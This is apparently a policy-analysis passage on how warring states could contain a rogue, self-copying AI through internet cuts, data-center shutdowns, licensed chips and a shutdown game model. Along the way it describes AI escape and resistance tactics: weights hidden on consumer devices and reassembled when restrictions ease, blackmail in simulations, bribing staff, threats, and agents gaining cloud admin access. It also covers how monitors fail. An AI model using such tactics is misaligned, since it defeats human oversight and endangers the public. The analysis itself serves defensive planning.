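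States could also try to shut down the internet's directory of names. This might be easier to arrange, because only 12 organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the directory. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would keep working for about a day, though, because other servers store copies of the directory, and an AI that had saved the numerical addresses wouldn't need the directory at all.

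Physically disconnecting the networks would require thousands of people to unplug cables at hundreds of sites. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but connections within countries, satellite links and the private networks of large technology companies would remain.

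The harm would extend to finance, public safety, traffic control, industrial equipment and the armed forces. Vermeer also points out that all three methods would contain the AI without removing it, and that people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

Two warring states that had planned together would have a much easier task than one government acting alone, because each could give lawful orders to its own network operators. They still couldn't disconnect neutral countries, where copies of the AI might survive until the links were restored.

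### What isolation would do to a rogue AI

The effect of a cut depends on where the AI is running. If it runs in a foreign data center and controls machines in the isolated country remotely, it loses control of them immediately. If it runs on chips inside the country, it keeps working and can still attack anything on the domestic network. Copies inside and outside the country could no longer easily share stolen passwords or divide up work, but each could carry on alone.

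A simple calculation shows why isolation is rarely enough. Suppose each copy starts *R* new ones before somebody removes it, and a share *s* of the new ones are abroad. If a fraction *l* of cross-border attempts still gets through the cut, each copy then starts

*R* × (1 − *s* + *s* × *l*)

new ones. With *R* = 5, *s* = 60% and *l* = 2%, isolation reduces the number from 5 to about 2.1. The outbreak grows more slowly, but it shrinks only if the number falls below 1. Engineers would therefore also have to find and remove copies more than twice as fast.

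The speed of the cut also matters. At the pace of the Palisade experiment, an AI could move to another machine two to four times while a cut like Iran's in January took effect. Egypt's providers finished disconnecting in less time than the AI in the experiment needed to make one copy.

A government could also slow the AI's copying by limiting bandwidth instead of cutting all connections. The 119-gigabyte model in that experiment takes about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. If operators limited each customer to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than a day, but hospitals could still send test results and officials could exchange messages. The limit would be much less useful against an AI built on a public model, because the AI could find the weights on a server inside the country. An AI could also send the file in pieces from many machines.

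Isolation hinders defenders too. They can't download software patches, compare file fingerprints with colleagues abroad or use security services that run in foreign clouds. Many companies would also lose access to machines they manage from another country. Each government should therefore store patches and removal tools at home before the cut, and keep a narrow, separate link open for its technical teams.

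### Why an enemy might misread it

A government about to launch a major attack might disconnect first to protect itself from retaliation over the internet. An enemy that sees a country suddenly disconnect may therefore put its forces on alert or strike first. It may also notice the preparations. A week before Iran's January shutdown, use of a modern web protocol on one Iranian mobile network fell from as much as 40% of requests to 5%, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*. A government at war should explain what it is doing to its enemies before its engineers begin testing filters.

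Civilians also miss warnings posted online. In June 2025, Israel posted evacuation notices for parts of Tehran on social media, but many residents couldn't see them because the Iranian government had restricted the internet. If both sides are still bombing each other while their networks are cut off to contain an AI, they would need to send such warnings by radio or through domestic phone networks.

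Negotiations are easier to protect. Washington and Tehran agreed to their ceasefire in April 2026 while most Iranians were offline, so leaders evidently had other means of communication. But the lower-ranking officials, hospital managers and network engineers who would do most of the work against an AI may rely on ordinary apps.

### A sequence for two enemies

Enemies have few direct connections, and most of what passes between them crosses neutral countries. A plan therefore has to include the neutral carriers. The two governments could proceed as follows:

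1. **Filter the most dangerous traffic immediately.** Each side blocks addresses that the AI is known to use, limits large outgoing transfers, and restricts remote logins and the renting of AI chips from abroad. Neither needs the other's consent, and these steps alone may buy several hours.
2. **Give notice.** If filtering isn't enough, the government that wants a full cut tells the enemy and the neutral carriers when it will begin. It should use a channel that the AI is unlikely to be reading, and give perhaps half an hour's warning. A longer warning would be more reassuring, but would leave the AI more time to move if it found out.
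3. **Cut together for a fixed time.** Both sides start at the same minute and stop after, say, six hours unless both agree to continue. A short list of exceptions covers hospitals, emergency warnings, the line between the governments and the technical teams.
4. **Use the time.** Engineers fix the security holes that the AI has been using, replace stolen passwords and remove the copies they can find.
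5. **Reconnect in stages.** Operators restore one network at a time and watch it for several hours before restoring the next.

The notice could be very short:

> From 18:00 to 24:00 UTC today we will block all traffic on our international links, except to the 40 addresses listed below. We are doing this to contain the AI we reported this morning. It is not preparation for an attack. This line will stay open.

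A fixed time limit is realistic. The Internet Society found that 83% of national shutdowns between 2019 and 2025 lasted a day or less. In 2025, it recorded 59 exam-related shutdowns. Iraq and Syria have repeatedly disconnected for a few hours during exams, so their operators have had more practice at disconnecting and reconnecting than those of richer countries. However, none of these governments had to coordinate with an enemy.

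If one side can't disconnect as completely as the other, the agreement should name steps that each can take, because demanding identical measures would delay both. For example, the United States might order its main cloud companies and largest carriers to block traffic to certain countries, while China closed its gateways.

Each government will also want to check that the other has kept its promise, which is difficult. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks still had public routes during the 2026 shutdowns, because the gateway was silently discarding traffic. An observer who looked only at routes would have missed the shutdown.

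Scans of the country's addresses were also misleading. After each shutdown, the number of Iranian machines that appeared to be online rose to about 3.6 times its earlier level. Equipment at the gateway was sending most of the replies, including replies for addresses that no machine can have. Some services that seemed to survive the shutdown were running on foreign networks.

To check that a country has cut itself off from the internet, the two enemies should combine several measurements, including traffic figures from neutral carriers and tests of machines they have chosen in advance. Even then, outsiders can't see inside the country's domestic network, where copies of the AI may still be communicating.

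Reconnection carries the greatest risk of reinfection. Before opening the first network, both sides could require that engineers fix the known security holes and that trap computers record no new intrusions for a full day. Networks would then open one at a time, so that if the AI reappears, operators close only the affected one. In May, Iran instead restored about 430 address blocks together within about 18 hours. That was convenient for users, but a surviving copy of an AI would have regained all those routes at once.

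A government may also have its own reasons for not reconnecting. Iran's shutdown outlasted the fighting, and the Internet Society describes a cut in part of Yemen that lasted 523 days. The agreement should therefore make reconnection automatic when the time limit expires, and require either side to give a technical reason for any extension.

### Signs of failure

New infections in other countries are the clearest sign of a leak if they began after the cut and trace back to the isolated country. Investigators should first check the list of exceptions. An approved account that suddenly sends large files at night may belong to the AI, or to an employee who is selling access. Hospitals and companies may also install satellite terminals to get around the cut, and each terminal opens a route the government doesn't control. If these terminals spread, the cut may have lasted too long or the list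 of exceptions may be too short.

If no copies of the AI appear abroad but infections at home keep rising, the cut is preventing its spread to other countries but the removal effort is failing. Extending the cut would add to the disruption without solving that problem, so engineers should look for the machines running the copies.

The enemy is probably using the AI as an excuse if its hacking units keep using links that it promised to close, or if it blocks news sites but leaves cloud services open. A military offensive during the cut would be worse. The other side would have good reason to reconnect at once and might refuse to disconnect again, even if the rogue AI was real. The first cut should therefore be short enough that neither side could gain much from cheating.

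## Shutting down the data centers a rogue AI runs on

Cutting networks slows a rogue AI's spread, but its existing copies keep running until someone shuts down the machines hosting them. Engineers can do that quickly in a large data center whose owner cooperates. If copies have reached home computers, it may be impossible to stop them all.

### Large data centers and scattered machines

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a best and a worst case for shutting down a rogue AI. In the best case, the AI has spread only to a few data centers that the authorities can easily locate, and shutting it down is technically fairly simple. In the worst case, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge. Barnett and colleagues aren't sure anyone could shut down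 such a system.

A large AI data center has a known address and owner, has staff on site, and uses as much electricity as a town. One order can stop thousands of chips. None of this is true of a gaming computer in a bedroom, and rented machines fall in between. A cloud company can close a customer's account in seconds, but an AI with stolen passwords or payment cards could open another elsewhere, perhaps in a neutral country. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but the model in the Palisade experiment needed only two rented chips, and a rental that small is easy to overlook.

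Scattered infections can last for years. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, eventually reached millions of them. Companies and researchers largely cut it off from its controllers, but several hundred thousand machines still carried it in 2015. Police have done better when they could send commands to the malware. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, acting under court warrants, had deleted a Chinese spying tool called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. French investigators had gained access to a server that controlled PlugX, which had a built-in command to delete itself that a rogue AI would be unlikely to have.

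The most capable models need far more hardware than a home computer has, so it makes sense to shut down the large data centers first. Small machines can still store pieces of the weights.

### The steps of a shutdown

1. Find the hardware. Engineers take the network addresses that the AI has used and ask the owner of each address which machine and which customer were behind it. Some of these machines will only be relaying traffic, so the engineers have to repeat the search from there.
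2. Identify who can switch it off. Several companies may have some control over the same machine.
3. Disconnect the machine from the network, so that the AI can't send out a copy when it notices what is happening. Then stop the job or cut the power.
4. Preserve the evidence. Engineers save the contents of the machine's memory before the power goes off, and keep its disks.
5. Check that the copies are gone, including any that are stored but not running.
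6. Restart clean. Staff rebuild each machine from trusted software, replace every password it held, and watch it before they reconnect it.

The options for the second step compare as follows:

| Who can act | What they can stop | What limits them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's developer | Jobs on its own servers | It can't reach copies on other people's machines |
| The cloud company | Any customer's jobs or account | It may not know what a customer is running |
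| The building's operator | Power to a row of machines or a whole hall | Unrelated customers lose service too |
| The electricity company | Grid power to the site | Batteries and diesel generators take over, often with fuel for a day or more |

Stopping only the AI's job lets other customers keep using the data center, but it relies on management software that the AI may control. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems in July. If investigators suspect that a rogue AI has similar access, staff should switch off the machines and the generators by hand.

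Cutting the power erases a machine's memory, which may hold the addresses of other copies or the key to encrypted files. A cloud company can usually freeze a rented machine and save its memory first. The saved file may contain a working copy of the AI, so engineers should store it offline and include it in their count of copies. If the AI is still spreading and saving the memory would take too long, it is better to cut the power and lose the evidence.

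The check for surviving copies has to be extremely thorough. Suppose there are 100 copies in a country and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A second, independent search that was equally good would lower it to about 1%.

Two teams can also estimate how many copies they have missed, the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the first team finds *a* copies, the second finds *b*, and *c* copies are found by both, the total is roughly *ab*/*c*. For example, if the teams find 60 and 50 copies, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 75. They have found 70 different copies between them, so about five remain. If the AI has hidden some copies especially well, both teams will tend to miss the same ones, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

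Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might plan for its return by splitting its weights among many consumer devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the AI. The reassembled AI might run very slowly, but it would know what had gone wrong the first time. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to keep their restrictions in place until they have neutralized the threat. Data centers would then restart in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnostic work. Replacing the hardware would be safer still, but few governments would pay for that unless the damage was already enormous.

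The timing of a reinfection helps show what the cleanup missed. If a rebuilt machine is reinfected while its outside links are still closed, a copy of the AI has probably survived inside the building, perhaps in a backup. If it is reinfected only after the links reopen, a stolen password or a copy abroad is more likely.

### What developers can already stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to track and stop the models running on its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room goes down, so an AI that disabled the system would cut off its own output.

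Deciding to shut down an AI could take much longer than the shutdown itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring tools are designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. In the worst case, about an hour passes between detection and shutdown, which is long enough for the AI in the Palisade experiment to copy itself. OpenAI wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems, according to Axios.

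A fast switch also helps only if someone notices the problem, and Anthropic's monitoring missed many of the simulated attacks in its own test. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which the company has fixed. Monitoring often relies on a model's written reasoning, but Fortune cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce that risk.

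OpenAI has also paused its own work twice. The first pause, announced on August 18, 2026, followed the Hugging Face attack and lasted two weeks. The second ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This second pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

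The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for days without a government order. They are weaker evidence about stopping a rogue AI, because OpenAI still controlled the machines and nothing was resisting. The company also decided for itself when to restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training. Governments could require something similar before a data center restarts after an outbreak, and an enemy's experts could read at least part of it.

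### Who could order a shutdown

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the California and New York laws deal mainly with companies' safety plans and incident reports. In an emergency, officials would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, court warrants or powers that Congress created for other purposes. For example, if the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can issue orders to protect the electricity system. This power might justify disconnecting data centers if the AI was attacking the grid, but nobody has tested it for this purpose.

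A bill in the House of Representatives would give the federal government a more direct power to shut down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

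That definition is usefully broad because officials wouldn't have to prove that the AI had escaped for good. But an order to a developer would achieve little if the AI was a downloadable Chinese model running on rented American chips. The government would also need authority over the companies that own the chips.

China already has a general system for emergencies, "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan sets out how to respond, and the three systems are the institutions, procedures and laws that support it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

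- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

China's guide for generative AI services uses the same phases and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. For the first two phases, Zhang and colleagues would also require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to particular safety measures if a model crossed a threshold. They deliberately focus on prevention, comparing their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so they don't specify who would order a data center to shut down.

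Under existing Chinese law, local governments lead the response to most emergencies, and the State Council, China's cabinet, leads the response to the most serious. The authorities can restrict the use of equipment and, in some security incidents, control an area's electricity supply. China therefore seems to have the broader legal powers, though a local official might hesitate to switch off a nationally important data center without Beijing's approval. Before a crisis, each government should name one office that can order a shutdown and tell the other side which it is.

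### Matching the shutdown to the danger

Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response and distinguishes an AI that deliberately resists control from an accidental failure, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene.

| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against an accidental failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: local measures, up to one data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, an AI that counters the rogue one | Automatic kill switches and compulsory human checks |
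| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdown of networks and denial of compute, with an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of compute |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cuts to power and industrial production, despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The measures against accidents work like the circuit breakers that stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have. They act automatically, and people can reset them soon afterwards. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected, as Control Room does. Measures against a resisting AI need a deliberate decision at each step, with more senior officials deciding as the harm grows. These measures remain in force until the government has verified that the threat is gone.

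The step from Class 0 to Class 1 may be sudden. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI that has escaped from one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three, so officials might have to go from closing one site to restricting a whole sector. Class 2 could cut off water, food and medical care for billions of people. It would need the highest political approval and a degree of certainty that governments may not have time to reach.

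The framework sets geopolitics aside and reserves simultaneous shutdowns across countries for the worst accidents. Two warring states would probably need them earlier, at Class 1, and against an AI that resists. Suppose one country shuts down its infected data centers from noon to 6 p.m. and the other from 6 p.m. to midnight. The AI can keep running in the second country during the first shutdown, then move back into the first country as machines restart there. If both shut down at noon and neither restarts until both have finished cleaning, the AI can't escape by moving between them, though copies in neutral countries may survive.

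Each side could partly check the other's shutdown from space, because a working data center gives off a lot of heat. Barnett and colleagues suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that chip factories have stopped. The same methods should work for large data centers, but they would not reveal two chips running in an office.

### Chips that need a license

Governments could find it easier to deny a rogue AI its compute if chips needed a valid operating license to run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed such chips in 2024, according to Axios. Each chip could check a digitally signed license and stop working when it expired. An AI that had taken over a data center would then lose the use of the chips when their licenses expired, unless it could obtain or forge new ones.

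The institute said that versions of the technology existed but needed protection against sophisticated tampering. Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic. They give controls inside chips their lowest grade for readiness, which means no working prototypes exist, and give data-center controls their highest. Chips already in use would stay unlicensed until their owners replaced them, which could take years.

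A state at war would not accept an off switch that its enemy might be able to use, for the more basic reason that the enemy could disable the state's military AI in the middle of a battle. China has already reacted strongly to a suspected off switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions.

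Each government could instead issue the licenses for all chips on its own territory, so the enemy couldn't refuse to renew them. But a government that bought foreign chips would still have to trust that the designer hadn't built in a backdoor, and an AI that stole the signing key could license the chips it runs on. For now, enemies would do better to rely on switches in their own data centers.

### RAND's last resorts

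If governments couldn't find or reach the machines, they might consider a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which Vermeer examined. A nuclear weapon exploding far above the ground would create sudden voltages in wires and circuits over a wide area. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, enough to ruin small components.

Most devices would receive a much weaker field. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. The electromagnetic pulse could therefore cripple the power grid while leaving many of the AI's chips intact. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off such a pulse.

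The number of weapons needed is another drawback. One explosion produces a field above 75% of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be staggered because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and it is not known how much.

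Other nuclear powers would see such an attack as the start of a nuclear war unless the attacker could convince them otherwise, which is nearly impossible between enemies. Two governments that trusted each other enough to agree on nuclear explosions could instead agree to switch off their data centers. Vermeer likewise considers it better to cut power to a group of data centers, or even a region, when the targets are known.

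Vermeer also considers two kinds of software that would spread from machine to machine as the rogue AI does. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would need to be highly capable at hacking. The vermin might need a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI could find and use it. The hunter would have to stay under human control while fighting an opponent with no such restrictions, but its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

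Vermeer finds these tools more promising than a pulse or a global internet shutdown, but they are still speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to clean up after containment, because they can't cut off the AI's networks or power as quickly as a direct shutdown can.

In 2003, somebody made a much simpler attempt by releasing Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers to delete another worm, Blaster, and install the missing security patch. Welchia's traffic overloaded networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

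If a country found an enemy program hunting for the rogue AI on its military computers, it would have good reason to treat the program as a cyberattack, since it would have broken in, spread and deleted files. The enemy could also use the hunt as cover for spying. Each government should therefore run these programs only on its own networks, and give the other side their fingerprints in advance so that defenders can recognize a stray copy.

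## Whether a state at war would switch off its own computers

Two governments at war may choose to keep their data centers running even if they are able to shut them down. Each would lose computers that its armed forces use, and an enemy that kept its own running could take advantage. The choice depends on how much each military relies on AI, how dangerous the rogue AI seems, and whether each government expects the other to shut down too.

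### What armed forces would lose

The best evidence on how much militaries depend on their computers comes from the 2026 war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted messages on one map. Maven picks out possible targets and suggests which unit could hit each one, and an officer can then order the strike from the same screen. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

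In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. An army that switched Maven off would struggle to return to the old methods because it would no longer have the staff.

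Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. If the United States had switched Maven off for six hours at that stage, and its forces had then managed only a tenth as many strikes, they would have hit roughly 70 to 110 fewer targets. That is less than 1% of the 13,000 that the White House counted in the first 38 days. On the opening day, a six-hour shutdown would have meant about 225 fewer targets. If engineers had needed ten days to clean the data centers at the later pace of strikes, the shortfall would have been 2,700 to 4,500.

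These figures are probably too high, because crews could still attack targets they had chosen beforehand. A count of targets is also a poor measure of military value. The first day's strikes hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary American assessment found that the military's maps did not show that the former military building had become a school. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error.

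The military would lose much more if the rogue AI were a copy of the model it uses. Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute over the company's limits on military use, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official quoted by CSIS, admitted that the department had relied on one AI vendor and couldn't easily switch to other models, because installing them on classified networks takes a lot of work. A government could reduce this loss by keeping a second, unrelated model ready on the same networks.

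Ukraine's Delta system, which gives its forces a shared map of the battlefield, runs on the public cloud, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. In 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed the military to keep Delta's servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. If a rogue AI got into those servers, Ukraine would need a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign government, to shut them down. Some Ukrainian drones also carry small chips that steer them to a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The chips would keep working even if every data center were shut down, so units at the front would lose their shared map but could still use these drones.

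Civilians often depend on the same computers. In March 2026, Iranian strikes took three Amazon data centers in the Gulf offline, and banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). A deliberate shutdown could do similar damage, though its planners could first move hospitals and banks to clean machines.

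### The shutdown game

A simple model shows when it makes sense to join a shutdown. Two states each decide whether to shut down or keep running, without knowing what the other will do. The model uses these quantities:

- *L* is the harm that each state suffers if nobody contains the AI.
- *p*, *q* and *r* are the chances of containment if both states shut down, if only one does, and if neither does.
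- *m* is the military cost of shutting down together with the enemy, and *M* is the cost of shutting down alone.
- *G* is what a state gains by running while the enemy is dark.

If the enemy shuts down, a state that joins in can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*L* + *m*. If it keeps running, it can expect to lose (1 − *q*)*L* − *G*. Joining is therefore better when

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *m* + *G*

If the enemy keeps running, shutting down alone costs (1 − *q*)*L* + *M*, while running costs (1 − *r*)*L*. Acting alone is therefore better when

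(*q* − *r*)*L* > *M*

Suppose that *L* = 100, *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2, *m* = 10, *M* = 30 and *G* = 15. Nobody has measured any of these values, so the numbers are only illustrative. A state's expected losses are then:

| | Enemy shuts down | Enemy keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State shuts down** | 30 | 100 |
| **State keeps running** | 55 | 80 |

A state does better by shutting down if the other does too (50 versus 25), but worse if it shuts down alone (10 versus 30). Both states do best if they shut down together. But shutting down together and staying on together are both stable outcomes, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Two governments that would each prefer a joint shutdown could therefore still leave everything on.

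A government gains 25 by shutting down if the enemy also does, and loses 20 if the enemy doesn't. It should therefore shut down only if it thinks the probability that the enemy will shut down is above 20/(20 + 25), or about 0.44.

Doubts about whether the threat is real raise that figure. If the government gives the threat only a 0.8 chance of being real, the expected harm falls from 100 to 80, while the military disadvantages of switching off stay the same. The government now gains 15 if both sides stop and loses 22 if it stops alone, so it needs a probability of about 0.59 that the enemy will stop too. If it gives the threat a chance of 0.5 or less, it should keep its computers running even if it is certain that the enemy will stop. Good evidence is therefore important both to convince each government that the threat is real and to assure it that the other is convinced.

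If a joint shutdown is less likely to work, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With *p* = 0.5, a state that joins the shutdown loses 60, while one that keeps its computers running when the enemy stops loses only 55. Each state now does better by running whatever the other does, so both lose 80 when they could have lost 60. Confidence in the enemy no longer helps, because a government that was sure the enemy would stop would keep its own computers running.

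*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) found the same two kinds of game in the race to build AI that can do most human mental work. In its model, two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. If a country gains more by accelerating than it loses from the shared risk, it accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss from the risk is greater, careful development by both becomes stable, but so does a race. The paper concludes that countries would also need ways to share information and verify each other's promises. A wartime shutdown is harder in one respect, because a state that shuts down alone may come under attack within the hour.

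### What would make a shutdown more likely

The probability of 0.44 is sensitive to the terms of the shutdown and to each side's circumstances. The following variations each start from the original example:

| Change | New values | How likely the enemy's shutdown must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides exempt half of their military AI | *m* = 5, *M* = 15, *G* = 7.5, *p* = 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Each side notices cheating and restarts after a fifth of the planned time | *M* = 6, *G* = 3 | 0.11 |
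| The leader fears blame at home | *m* = 20, *M* = 40 | 0.67 |
| Some private owners ignore the order | *p* = 0.6 | 0.80 |
| The state relies on AI much more than its enemy | *m* = 30, *M* = 50 | 0.89 |

**Exemptions.** Chips inside drones and computers with no outside connection are harder for a rogue AI to reach, so both sides could leave some of them on. A partial shutdown is less likely to contain the AI than a full one, but it weakens each military much less. If half of the military AI is exempt, however, a state no longer gains by joining when *p* falls below 0.425. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, probably on a removable drive.

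The enemy would also have to believe that an exempt computer was really military and disconnected. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking one means prying into the other. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on features that tell the two apart, such as distinct hardware. Two states at war could more simply exchange a short list of exempt buildings and cut those buildings' outside cables.

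The enemy may notice within hours, from the heat and power use, that a large data center is still running. The second row of the table assumes that the state that kept its promise then restarts, leaving the AI about as free as if neither had shut down. The cheater therefore loses the much larger benefit of containment in exchange for a short advantage. This deterrent works only if a state can restart quickly, so each state should test its ability to do so before agreeing to shut down. Any small sites that escape notice probably matter less to the military balance.

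**Stages.** The two sides could also switch off a few data centers at a time and check each other before going on. Neither would then risk much at any stage. But the AI could move to machines that were still running, so there should be only a few stages, close together. Stages also do little to solve a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues explain that cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is the last. Each expects the other to cheat in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first round.

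**Domestic politics.** A leader who switches off military computers will take the blame if the enemy attacks while they are off. If the shutdown prevents an AI disaster, voters can't see that benefit. Even the American officials and analysts who played RAND's exercise, set in peacetime, had little idea what unplugging infrastructure would do to the economy. It would help if both leaders announced the shutdown at the same time, and if military commanders had already practiced fighting without their AI. Regular practice would also lower *m* and *M* directly.

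Companies own most of the large data centers in the United States, and an owner may delay shutting down because it would lose money or break contracts. The government could promise compensation in advance and protect companies from lawsuits. It should also tell the enemy which owners have complied, because the enemy might otherwise mistake one company's delay for bad faith by the government.

The last row of the table may be the hardest to change. In the war with Iran, the United States used AI for thousands of strikes, and Iran had much less to switch off. In such a lopsided war, the side that depends more on AI would need to be almost certain that the enemy would cooperate, even though a joint shutdown is still the best outcome for it. The other side could offer to give up something of similar military value during the same hours. Demanding that both sides switch off the same number of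 computers would make the imbalance worse.

### If the AI offers to help one side

To keep running, a rogue AI could try to disrupt the shutdown by offering one belligerent something valuable, such as the enemy's passwords or war plans. No AI is known to have made such an offer to a government. But in simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, leading models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice.

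In the original example, a state gains 25 by joining a shutdown when the enemy does. If the AI offered help worth more than 25, the state would be tempted to keep its computers on. A smaller offer could also make it less willing to join. If the help were worth 10, the state would join only if it thought the enemy was at least about 67% likely to do so, up from 44% without the offer.

The government also has to judge whether the AI would keep its word. No court could enforce the bargain, and the AI would need the government only until it had found enough computers elsewhere. If the government thinks there is one chance in four that the AI will deliver, the promised help would have to be worth more than 100, which is the entire harm from failing to contain it. The AI could get around this distrust by helping first, but the government could then accept the help and shut it down anyway. The AI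 would therefore do better to hand over small pieces of information and keep promising more.

Governments have made risky bargains of this kind with people. In April 1917, Germany let Vladimir Lenin cross its territory by train to reach Russia, hoping that he would weaken the Russian war effort. Lenin's government left the war in March 1918. But Germany had also helped create a hostile revolutionary state that encouraged communists inside Germany. A rogue AI would be a more dangerous partner, because it would already be on the government's computers.

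The AI could make the same offer to both sides. If both accepted, their advantages might largely cancel out, and both would still have an uncontrolled AI on their networks. The best defense is probably for the two governments to agree to show each other any message from the AI immediately. Neither could verify that the other was doing so, but each would know that the AI might later reveal a secret bargain.

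The AI may also approach individuals. It could offer money to a data center technician or tell a general that the enemy is about to break the agreement. So no single person should be able to cancel a shutdown or restart a machine, and staff should treat any offer as a possible trick by enemy intelligence.

If one side had made a secret bargain with the AI, the AI might start to spare that side's networks while still attacking the other's, or that side might repeatedly find technical reasons to delay. Its forces might also seem to know things that their spies could hardly have learned. These signs would justify asking for an inspection by a neutral country, though they wouldn't prove a bargain, since ordinary espionage can have the same results.

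The AI could also make threats, for example to black out the first country that switches off a data center. This would make shutting down riskier. Both sides should therefore prepare their power grids for manual operation beforehand and switch off their data centers at the same minute, so that neither is first.

### Disabling the enemy's data centers by force

A government that doesn't trust its enemy to shut down its computers could try to disable them itself. Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed this is possible. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, its two data centers in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. These are thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war. An Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how it supported the enemy's military, according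 to Kahn.

The strikes may have missed military AI altogether. Georgia Tech cites legal researchers who note that American military data normally has to stay in the United States or on its bases. An attacker looking for a rogue AI could easily make the same mistake, because nobody can tell from the air what a building's computers are running.

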